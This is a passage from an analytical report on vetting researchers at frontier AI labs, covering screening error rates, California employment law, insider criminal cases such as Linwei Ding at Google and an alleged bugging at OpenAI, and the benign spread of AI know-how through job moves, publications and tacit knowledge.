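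A lab could instead investigate the 203 people further. If a second screen had the same error rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 23 people would remain under suspicion, two or three of them leakers. But if both screens treated relatives in China as a warning sign, they would tend to flag the same innocent people. The National Research Council thought that combining methods could help in principle, but found no serious studies of this. It advised using a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

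The results would also look better if leaking were more common. If 40 of the 2,000 researchers would leak, the original screen would flag about 228 people, of whom 32 (14%) would be leakers. Casual leaks of AI methods may well be that common. But a screen built to find foreign agents would probably catch fewer than 80% of people who talk too freely to friends, since they may have no suspicious ties, debts or violations.

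### What vetting does besides finding leakers

These calculations leave out other benefits of vetting. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably had some value in deterring violations, discouraging poor risks from applying and prompting people to admit what they had done. These effects depend on people believing the test works. The council also warned that too much faith in the test could lead managers to relax other precautions, and a lab that regarded its vetted staff as safe could make the same mistake.

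Vetting can also expose false identities like those Anthropic has reported among its applicants, because a lab can usually check a degree or a past job with the university or former employer.

Checks can also uncover pressure early enough for an employer to help, but the result depends on what the employer does next. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin, told his supervisors that he was unhappy and asked them to take away his clearance. They recommended counseling and left him in the job, and he went on to spy for East Germany for years. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the aircraft maker Northrop, was in debt after his marriage failed. In Herbig and Wiskoff's account, the prospect of vetting added to the pressure, because he feared he would lose his clearance and his job at his next reinvestigation. He tried to sell secrets to the Soviets to get out of trouble.

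An investigation can reduce harm even if it doesn't uncover the spying. Army investigators looked into David Boone in 1990, two years after he had volunteered to spy for the Soviets. They didn't discover the spying, but they noticed his debts and revoked his access. Revoking access would be less effective at a lab if the researcher already knew the valuable part of a method, although it would still keep them from learning newer methods.

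Reporting duties give colleagues a reason to speak up. Michael Allen's co-workers at a naval air station in the Philippines reported his excessive photocopying, free spending and boasts about foreign agents, and investigators then filmed him hiding classified documents in his clothes. But people often prefer not to interfere. Carney recalled that colleagues twice walked in while he was photographing secret documents, apologized and left. In a national poll that Herbig and Wiskoff cite, respondents split evenly between those who would report a co-worker's security violation at once and those who would speak to the person first.

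Colleagues may be more useful than any database for detecting leaks that happen in conversation. They might hear that a researcher has been discussing unpublished work with friends at another lab and tell a manager, who could stop it with a quiet reminder. Such reporting works only if staff know which information is secret and trust the lab to respond fairly.

### What a private employer in California may check

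A lab can lawfully verify identity, education and past employment, ask for references, and check names against official lists of restricted parties. It can also ask staff to disclose outside work and other conflicts of interest. It lacks a government agency's access to intelligence files. People also have less reason to answer a lab's questionnaire truthfully, because lying to a private employer usually risks only their job, while lying on a government clearance form is a federal crime.

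Private employers face tighter limits on some of the checks used in a clearance investigation. California's Fair Chance Act generally bars employers from asking about criminal convictions before making a conditional offer. The state's Labor Code restricts the use of credit reports but exempts jobs that involve access to trade secrets, an exemption that should cover many frontier researchers. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants, so the polygraph is useful to labs mainly for what it can teach them about screening in general.

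The Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act allows a lab to hire an outside firm to look into candidates if the lab meets the disclosure duties. Those duties are looser when an employer already suspects an employee of specific misconduct, which would help a lab investigate a leak but not routinely screen hundreds of researchers. A lab that used software to score its staff for risk might also have to comply with state rules on automated decisions, which Just Security lists among the complications for employers.

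Under a proposal in Just Security, federal agencies would keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation. The lab would benefit from information that no private firm can lawfully obtain, but neither the lab nor the researcher could easily tell whether the recommendation was based on strong evidence or a mistaken identity.

People who lose a government clearance can often contest the decision. Aftergood quotes a lawyer describing hearings at the Defense Department's appeals office, where administrative judges hear lawyers for both sides, examine evidence and allow cross-examination. A lab employee who lost access because of a one-line federal recommendation would need something similar, but *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* doesn't set out an appeal process. Without one, a lab might follow every negative recommendation to be safe, including those about people who would never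 have leaked.

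## What do the criminal cases show about insiders who took AI secrets?

Criminal cases offer another way to judge vetting, because court papers often show when an insider began taking secrets, what warning signs existed and how the employer found out. American prosecutors have charged several engineers at companies working on AI, self-driving cars and advanced chips. The useful questions in each case are what the person took, what a check before hiring would have revealed, what continuous vetting might have revealed later, and what exposed them.

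### The two federal offenses

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offenses involving trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Methods and techniques can qualify even if nobody has written them down.

- Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) requires proof that someone knowingly stole, copied, passed on or received a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, or an organization or agent acting for one. The maximum penalty for each count is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine.
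- Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) requires no foreign connection. Prosecutors must prove that the person intended the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum for each count is ten years and $250,000.

Both offenses cover attempts and conspiracies, and both cover communicating a secret as well as copying it. A researcher who explained a training recipe to a rival in conversation could therefore commit a crime without taking any files. But prosecutors would have to prove what the researcher said, and that it was a particular secret rather than the general skill that engineers take from job to job. Copied documents make both points much easier to prove.

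### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he moved more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The material included chip blueprints and covered the hardware and software Google's data centers use to train large AI models, according to prosecutors cited in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight excludes computing hardware, so much of this was not an algorithmic secret. The software that makes thousands of chips work together on one training run is closer to being one.

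The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) alleges that Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

He had begun planning a career elsewhere. A few weeks after the first uploads, a Beijing startup offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus shares. He later spent about five months in China, where he met potential investors. In 2023 he founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup program. He cited his experience with Google's internal systems, and MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed funding in return for a stake, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

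A check before hiring would probably have found nothing useful, because the thefts began three years after Ding joined. Continuous vetting had a better chance of catching him. Ordinary checks of American police and credit records would have missed a job offer from Beijing, but a rule requiring staff to report outside work and long trips abroad would have given Google something to ask about. A search of Chinese company records might have done the same. But Google's experience suggests that Ding would have lied.

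In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, said he wasn't planning to leave, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. Google staff searched his earlier network activity only after learning this, and found the main thefts about 19 months after they had begun. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building, which made Ding appear to be at work while he was in China.

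Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, and in February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026, after an 11-day trial. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but acquitted him of the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government.

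Prosecutors did have some evidence of such an intention. Ding had stressed China's national AI policies in presentations to investors, and in late 2023 he applied to a talent program sponsored by Shanghai's government, saying he would help China develop world-class computing power. The jury thought this was enough. A judge may overturn a guilty verdict only if no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence, so the acquittal implies that the slides and the application proved very little. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google still failed to detect it for more than a year, which reflects poorly on the company's defenses.

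On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

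On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected to MiraclePlus under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which allows sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The department did not need to prove that the theft would benefit China's government, the point on which the espionage charges had failed.

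### The recording device at OpenAI

The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, is much less certain. He faces one count under the federal Wiretap Act for using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The count carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. Their allegations are unproven, and he is presumed innocent.

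On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Leaders often discussed unpublished research and product plans there. Alfozan, who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, had no authority to use the room. Cameras elsewhere in the offices had recorded him near it on ten days in September.

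*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes further allegations from an FBI affidavit. About six weeks before the device was installed, Alfozan asked an internal OpenAI assistant which rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to get help building an encrypted recorder. After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and on October 5 the camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second, similar circuit board in his bag. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

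Nobody has shown that any secret was taken from OpenAI. The company could not recover or decrypt the files on the recorder's memory card, and it is unknown whether the device captured a conversation. But if the allegations are true, the target was information people share by talking.

A check before hiring would have shown that Abdulrahman Alfozan was a Saudi citizen who had been a legal US resident since 2020. Kanchwala's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that his LinkedIn profile lists jobs at Meta and Nash and studies at MIT and Berkeley. These facts don't distinguish him from many other engineers.

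Continuous vetting might have found more. Prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. In May, the royal wrote that the kingdom needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. Automated record checks don't cover private messages, so OpenAI would have had to rely on Alfozan to report the contact.

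His public statements were easier to find. In a September podcast, Alfozan said that he and other Saudi professionals in Silicon Valley had formed a group to advise Saudi organizations, including the social insurance agency. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes the New York Times reporting on this and describes the argument over foreign staff that followed the arrest. Advising a social insurance agency might have justified a conversation about conflicts of interest, but it is not evidence of spying.

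An insider-risk program had the most direct clues. An engineer asking where executives meet or walking past a conference room means little. The questions and repeated visits look more suspicious together, but someone would have had to connect them. Other employees who went near the room on ten days in a month presumably had innocent reasons.

The case also shows a gap in proposals to vet people according to their level of access. An engineer who isn't allowed into an executive conference room might get only a light check, but he can still stand outside the door and listen. If a lab vets only the people who are supposed to know a secret, it also has to prevent everyone else from overhearing it.

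The government's theory of the case has not yet held up well. At a hearing on October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the court he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both, and that more charges might follow. Five weeks later, Tse approved his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

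The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defense wrongly assumed in its motion that their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On November 25 they asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release, and a hearing was set for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

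### Engineers who left for rival car companies

Earlier cases from the self-driving car industry look less like spying and more like ordinary career moves. Anthony Levandowski helped start Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. He downloaded about 14,000 of its files in December 2015, resigned the next month and started a self-driving truck company, Otto, which Uber bought in 2016. Waymo was already looking into his departure when a supplier mistakenly copied it on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board. The board closely resembled Waymo's design for lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with lasers. The downloads were then found in Google's records.

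Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one, which concerned a weekly progress file listing the project's goals and technical problems, including those the team had already overcome. In August 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had begun the sentence.

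A senior engineer already knows much of what is in a file like that. Levandowski left a trail because he opened the document after resigning. If he had relied on his memory of the same problems, there would have been no access log.

A clearance-style search for foreign influence would have been little help with Anthony Levandowski, because he went to another American company. A review of outside business interests might have done better, since Google later alleged in arbitration that he had secretly been involved with competing lidar companies while working on its self-driving cars.

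Three Apple engineers faced charges over the company's now-abandoned car project:

- Xiaolang Zhang told Apple in 2018 that he was leaving for XMotors, a Chinese electric car company. His manager found him evasive, and security staff discovered that he had downloaded files and removed hardware from a lab while on paternity leave. Agents arrested him at San Jose's airport before a flight to China. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and received a 120-day sentence in 2024.
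- Jizhong Chen attracted attention in January 2019 when a colleague saw him taking photographs in a restricted workspace. Prosecutors alleged that he had more than two thousand project files on a personal hard drive and had applied for a job at a Chinese competitor.
- Weibao Wang allegedly accepted a job with the US subsidiary of a Chinese company more than four months before telling Apple that he was leaving. Apple reviewed its access logs after he had gone. Agents searched his home in June 2018, and he flew to China that night. An indictment unsealed in 2023 accuses him of taking source code for the car's software.

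An undisclosed job offer is an obvious thing to look for in all three cases, but a large share of any lab's researchers may be talking to a competitor at a given time, and few tell their employer. The offer is much more informative when the lab can see in its logs that the same person has started collecting files unrelated to their work.

### Recent cases involving chips

A check before hiring could have found more about Chenguang Gong than about any other defendant in these cases. He worked for a few months in 2023 at a research company in the Los Angeles area, where he moved more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices. Some of the files described space-based sensors that detect nuclear missile launches. He took many of the files after accepting a job with a competitor. Gong pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets in 2025 and, according to California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineer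 Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures*, received a 46-month sentence.

Between 2014 and 2022, while working for other American companies, Gong had repeatedly applied to Chinese government talent programs with proposals for technology similar to his employers' work. A thorough investigation might have found those applications, but an ordinary employment check probably wouldn't have, since his previous employers may not have known about them. Gong was a US citizen, so a rule limiting the job to citizens would not have excluded him.

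In February 2026 prosecutors announced charges against three Silicon Valley engineers: Samaneh Ghandali, her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, and her sister, Soroor Ghandali. They allegedly took secrets about mobile processors from Google and other companies, and some of the material allegedly ended up in Iran. Google's security systems flagged suspicious activity by Samaneh Ghandali in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. Prosecutors say that members of the group then photographed computer screens. Photographing a screen avoids a file-transfer log but leaves pictures that investigators can find, while memorizing the information leaves no copy to find.

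### The cases side by side

The table combines established facts with allegations. Chen, Wang, Alfozan and the Ghandali group appear as prosecutors describe them.

| Person | What they took | Check before hiring | Continuous vetting | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Files on AI chips and data-center software | Probably nothing | Long stay in China, outside job, own company | Pitch to investors, then upload logs |
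| Alfozan (alleged) | Possibly recordings; none recovered | Saudi citizenship, ordinary career | Contact with a royal, if he reported it; public advisory work | Staff found the device |
| Levandowski | Files on self-driving cars | Nothing clearly disqualifying | Alleged ties to competing lidar companies | Misdirected email, then download logs |
| Zhang | Car-project files and hardware | Nothing known | Plans to join XMotors, if he disclosed them | Resignation, then logs and camera footage |
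| Chen (alleged) | Car-project files and photographs | Nothing known | Application to a competitor, if he disclosed it | A colleague |
| Wang (alleged) | Source code and other files | Nothing known | Job accepted months before he left | Access logs checked after he left |
| Gong | Files on missile-detection sensors | Talent-program applications | Little time to find anything new | Transfers to personal devices |
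| Ghandali group (alleged) | Processor files and screen photographs | Nothing known | Travel to Iran, though many people visit family there | Google's security systems |

Gong was the only one whose history before hiring contained a warning closely related to the later theft. In most of the other cases, the useful signs were undisclosed jobs or businesses that appeared after the person had joined. To catch someone like Levandowski, a lab would need to ask questions that go beyond the clearance guidelines.

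Employers usually confirmed the theft from their own logs, often after a resignation, a colleague or an outsider gave them a reason to look. This supports spending on good records and on careful checks when people leave. It also suggests that after a suspicious event, labs should examine a longer period of the employee's activity, which Google failed to do when it first questioned Ding.

### Why the cases reveal so little about remembered secrets

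A leak becomes a criminal case only if the employer notices it, reports it and persuades prosecutors to act, and prosecutors believe they can prove it. Companies may prefer to avoid the publicity, or to sue a former employee in civil court, where the standard of proof is lower. A leak is more likely to get through each of these steps if it leaves physical or digital evidence.

Prosecutions can give a badly distorted picture of how secrets leak. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers leak 100 secrets, 20 by copying files and 80 from memory. If one in four file thefts leads to charges but only one in 200 leaks from memory does, prosecutors would bring five file cases and 0.4 memory cases on average. Files would account for 93% of prosecutions but only 20% of leaks.

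If the mix were reversed, with 80 file thefts and 20 leaks from memory, files would account for more than 99% of prosecutions. All eight cases in a sample would then involve files about 96% of the time, compared with about 54% under the first mix, so a sample of eight could not reliably distinguish between the two. The fact that all eight cases in the table involve files, photographs or a device is therefore very weak evidence that leaks from memory are rare.

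Prosecutors can sometimes prove a case against an insider who took secrets only in memory. Robert Hoffman, the retired Navy man who reconstructed submarine secrets, went to prison because he wrote them down for undercover FBI agents. An AI researcher who answers a new colleague's question is unlikely to leave such clear evidence, and the colleague may not know that the answer came from another lab's private research.

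The sample may also exaggerate the role of people with ties to China, because investigators find more cases where they look harder. In 2020 the FBI's director said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours, according to California Insider. This focus isn't arbitrary, though, since China's government and companies have strong reasons to want American AI technology.

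The criminal cases are also biased against vetting, because they leave out its successes. If a lab rejects an applicant with a false identity, or moves an employee away from sensitive work after a worrying report, no theft occurs and there is no court case. Prosecutions consist almost entirely of cases that screening failed to prevent, so they are good evidence that vetting can miss people but reveal little about how often it works.

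The penalties look modest next to what a frontier researcher can earn. Ding and Zhang each received less than a year, and Levandowski served no prison time. Gong's 46 months is a more serious deterrent. But a researcher who shares only what they remember has less reason to fear any of these sentences, because they appear very unlikely to be prosecuted. Many such researchers would not think of themselves as thieves, and often they would be right, since a great deal of valuable know-how moves between companies legally.

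## How does AI know-how spread when nobody steals it?

Benign diffusion is the spread of know-how without theft. It can happen when researchers change jobs, talk to each other or publish, when outsiders work out a method by studying a product, or when separate groups discover the same thing. A lab gains less by vetting the people who know a secret if it would soon reach rivals in one of these ways.

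The line between sharing know-how and stealing it isn't sharp. A researcher who brings ten years of engineering judgment to a rival has stolen nothing, but may be breaking the law by reciting last month's training settings. A lot of talk falls between these cases and breaches a confidentiality agreement without anyone meaning harm.

### Job moves and new companies

Economists have long seen employees changing firms as a main way technical knowledge spreads. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) extends this idea to AI.

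One hypothesis is that people learn the relevant skills by working at advanced companies and take those skills with them when they leave. The firm that hires them then benefits from research it didn't pay for.

Frontier labs have exchanged people in this way from the start. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, who had run research at OpenAI, and Tom Brown, lead author of its GPT-3 paper. In 2025 Meta recruited a group of OpenAI researchers for its Superintelligence Lab, including Trapit Bansal, who had helped create OpenAI's reasoning models, and Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta made the lab's chief scientist. The Chinese company Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and made him its chief AI scientist. Each move gave the new employer someone who knew how a competitor worked, though none is evidence that anyone disclosed a secret.

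The broadest data on such moves come from *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used about 535 million employment records to trace moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The tenth of firms that hired the most people from AI jobs made 55.8% of those hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022. Yet in an average year, only 72.6% of the American firms at the center of the AI hiring network kept their position, compared with 90.5% in the network for other jobs.

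AI expertise therefore seems to concentrate in a few companies at a time, and not always the same ones. But the data end in 2022, before most of the competition to build chatbots, and they cover AI jobs at firms such as Walmart and JPMorgan Chase as well as technology companies. They also don't measure what each person knows, so an engineer who knows a secret training recipe counts the same as one who forecasts demand for groceries.

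*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied as undergraduates in China. Many people therefore have professional ties to both countries, but the figure doesn't show how many return to China or what they know when they do.

### Conversation and conferences

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's design. Three months later, the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 combined eight networks of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, then an engineer at Meta, wrote that he had heard the same, and guessed that people were passing such information around but didn't want to say it publicly. OpenAI did not confirm the description. If it was right, someone with inside knowledge had probably talked, perhaps without thinking of it as a leak.

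Aschenbrenner described a similar atmosphere a year later in *Situational Awareness*, with researchers chatting at parties and rumors that claimed to describe various labs' advances in detail. A competitor can learn from such a rumor which approach to try, even if the rumor leaves out everything needed to make the approach work.

The experts in the RAND workshop ranked human channels highest, and those channels include more than spying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count innocent talk at conferences and social events among the major risks, since AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly. But the ranking also covered bribery and planted employees, so it doesn't show that innocent talk spreads more know-how than theft does.

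### Papers and open releases

For years, a competitor could learn most of what it needed by reading published research. According to *Situational Awareness*, the labs published nearly everything until about 2022, including the best way to divide computing power between model size and data. The leading labs then stopped publishing their advances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Much of that progress came while the labs were still publishing.

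Companies outside the leading American labs have continued to publish important methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed, the kind of knowledge a departing researcher might otherwise carry to a rival. Within days, a Berkeley team led by the doctoral student Jiayi Pan had reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, for about $30 of computing.

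In a passage about what thieves could gain, RAND uses DeepSeek to show how good algorithms can make up for limited hardware. But RAND doesn't claim that DeepSeek stole its methods, so the example equally supports the view that a rival can get far through its own research and other people's papers. DeepSeek's success also took more money than the well-known figure of $5.6 million, which covered only the final training run of an earlier model. Analysts put its hardware spending at well over $500 million.

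### Inference from a product

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It hid the model's full reasoning from users but announced that performance improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Competitors now knew that the approach worked and roughly what to try. DeepSeek and Alibaba released reasoning models in November, Google followed in December, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Anthropic added extended thinking to Claude in February.

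The speed of this response supports RAND's view that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer the concept of reasoning models. But other labs had already been working on reasoning, so they may not have learned everything from o1. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, a form of copying that needs no insider.

Just knowing that something works can save a competitor a great deal of doubt. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis points out that every country that tried to build a nuclear weapon after 1945 at least knew it was possible. A lab that sells a product based on a secret method can't avoid showing competitors that such a product is possible.

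### Independent discovery

After DeepSeek published its paper on R1, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The day R1 came out, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5. Both companies rewarded their models for correct answers, and neither relied on grading each step of the reasoning. Both teams had seen o1, so their discoveries were not fully independent, but each still had to work out a training method that OpenAI had kept secret.

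Strict secrecy doesn't prevent competitors from developing the same technology. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied the spread of a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory first operated in 1968. The work stayed classified for two years, but a British and a French laboratory built the more advanced version of the laser at most six months after the Canadian one did. The simpler version apparently hadn't occurred to them, so it can be hard to predict a competitor's progress from how difficult an idea looks.

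Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a test of independent discovery that the American weapons laboratory at Livermore ran in the 1960s. The laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper, but they didn't have to build it.

### What written instructions leave out

Building something often requires tacit knowledge, the skill that written instructions leave out. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition, which contrasts it with explicit knowledge, the kind people can put into words or symbols and store in a document. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by MacKenzie and Spinardi, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain.

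Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the Canadian laser or were trying to. None of them had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The scientists learned through visits, phone calls and transfers of staff. Of the 12 main links through which the know-how spread, four involved someone moving for a long period.

In a Physics Today *Q&A*, Collins explained one reason why lasers built from a circuit diagram failed. Builders naturally put a heavy electrical component on the bench, which made the wire connecting it to the laser too long. Anyone who had visited a working laser would have seen a metal frame holding the component close to the electrode. The diagram was accurate, but it didn't show that the wire's length mattered.

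The experts didn't always know what mattered either. One laboratory couldn't machine its electrodes to the precise shape the source laboratory had specified. But another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly by hand, and an American group built one with pieces of aluminum banister rail.

Personal contact didn't guarantee openness. Competing scientists often let visitors in and answered their questions, but volunteered nothing. Collins thought etiquette probably allowed a visitor to memorize the equipment but not photograph it. AI researchers may be similarly selective with friends at other labs, so a conversation could reveal the general idea but not the details that make it work.

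A gap in tacit knowledge can last for decades. Russian physicists measured how long a sapphire crystal kept vibrating, and Western groups failed to match the result for about 20 years. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes the delay partly to skills the Western groups lacked.

### What happened to stolen bomb designs

Nuclear weapons provide a better test of how much stolen documents help. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design effort, said that the information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

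But the Soviet Union also had to create a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so missing skills explain only part of the delay. Pakistan may be a clearer case. According to news reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but this seems to have done little to speed up its program.

American nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a new colleague needed about five years to become useful, even with a background in relevant physics. One had tried to write a classified textbook setting out everything designers knew, and found it impossible. MacKenzie warns that some of this testimony came from people who were resisting a ban on nuclear tests and so had reason to stress the value of experience.

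Having experienced people didn't guarantee that a country could copy the bomb quickly. Several British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain took from 1947 to 1952 to test its own. Other countries' first tests also seem to have succeeded, usually without much contact with people from an earlier program. MacKenzie accepts that this counts against the strongest claims for tacit knowledge. Dennis concludes, more moderately, that a program without tacit knowledge will probably take longer, cost more and fail more often early on, but won't necessarily stop.

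### How much of this applies to AI

AI developers have an advantage over laser builders because a copy of a program normally behaves like the original. The quick reproduction of R1's basic effect suggests that skilled people can sometimes work from a paper alone. A full frontier training run is much harder to reproduce. Engineers have to notice when it is going wrong and decide whether to change the data, settings or hardware, and they may not be able to write down everything that guides those decisions.

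Some tacit knowledge also becomes explicit over time. Dennis cites a method for copying DNA that at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands" and later became a machine that laboratories could buy. An AI technique can become explicit in a similar way once someone puts it into free software that other engineers can install.

A thief with a secret document may still face months of failed attempts to make the method work, so losing the document might do less harm than it first appears. A rival that hires one of the people who made the method work gets someone who can explain the document and notice what it leaves out. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that nondisclosure agreements may limit specific disclosures but don't stop this kind of expertise from spreading. A lab would therefore gain most from vetting its experienced engineers, but they are also the people competitors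 are most eager to hire openly.

### Does most know-how move innocently?

No study appears to measure how much AI know-how spreads through theft and how much through benign diffusion. Successful thefts may never be discovered, and innocent exchanges are also hard to trace. Collins quotes a physicist who said that many colleagues forget within six months who gave them an idea.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) provides the best indirect evidence. It separates the effects of greater computing power, shared advances and techniques particular to one company. In models below the frontier, shared and proprietary techniques contributed about equally to gains in efficiency. Proprietary techniques mattered less in advancing the frontier itself. This implies that much know-how reaches the whole industry, though companies keep some valuable methods to themselves.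 The paper doesn't show how the shared methods spread, so a technique that several companies had stolen could look like ordinary shared progress.

Private methods could also become more important. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses a model in which smaller developers eventually catch up with the leaders, partly because better algorithms benefit everyone. It acknowledges that secrecy could slow this considerably, although they would still catch up in the long run if some progress remained shared.

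Most AI methods very likely spread without theft. The field published most of its methods for years, and engineers change jobs far more often than prosecutors uncover theft. But a few secrets could account for most of the value. In an invented example, 95 methods worth one unit each spread innocently, and spies steal five worth 50 units each. Theft then accounts for 5% of the methods but 72% of the value.

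A state may not need to steal the most valuable secrets. The central idea behind o1 was among the most important of its time, and OpenAI revealed it by launching the product. A state's companies can also recruit the people who know a method. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese lab could offer someone $100 million to join, and such an offer might work better than stealing a file.

Theft is most useful before a product launch, or when the product doesn't reveal the method behind it and the people who know the method won't move to a rival. Press reports mentioned an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* in November 2023, ten months before o1 appeared. A spy who obtained the details then could have given a rival a head start over everyone who waited for the launch. Governments that can't attract frontier researchers, such as North Korea's, also have more reason to steal than those with strong AI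 companies of their own.

The reply is therefore plausible for hidden training methods, but public evidence can't show how many exist or what they are worth. The reply is much weaker for ideas that become obvious once customers can use the product.

### Which channels vetting can affect

Vetting can affect a channel only if the information passes through someone the lab can check. The table includes deliberate theft for comparison.

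| Channel | Does vetting affect it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Job moves | Slightly | Disclosure rules may reveal a conflict of interest, but they don't remove what a departing researcher knows |
| New companies | Slightly | Checks on outside business may reveal a founder's plans before they leave |
| Innocent conversation | Slightly | Colleagues may report careless talk, but a background check is unlikely to predict it |
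| Papers and open releases | No | A lab can review its own publications, but it has no control over what others publish |
| Inference from a product | No | Outsiders can study the product without help from an employee |
| Independent discovery | No | The discoverers work for someone else |
| Deliberate theft or spying | Partly | Checks may catch a false identity or a suspicious contact, and may deter some people |

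## What may a researcher in California take to a rival?

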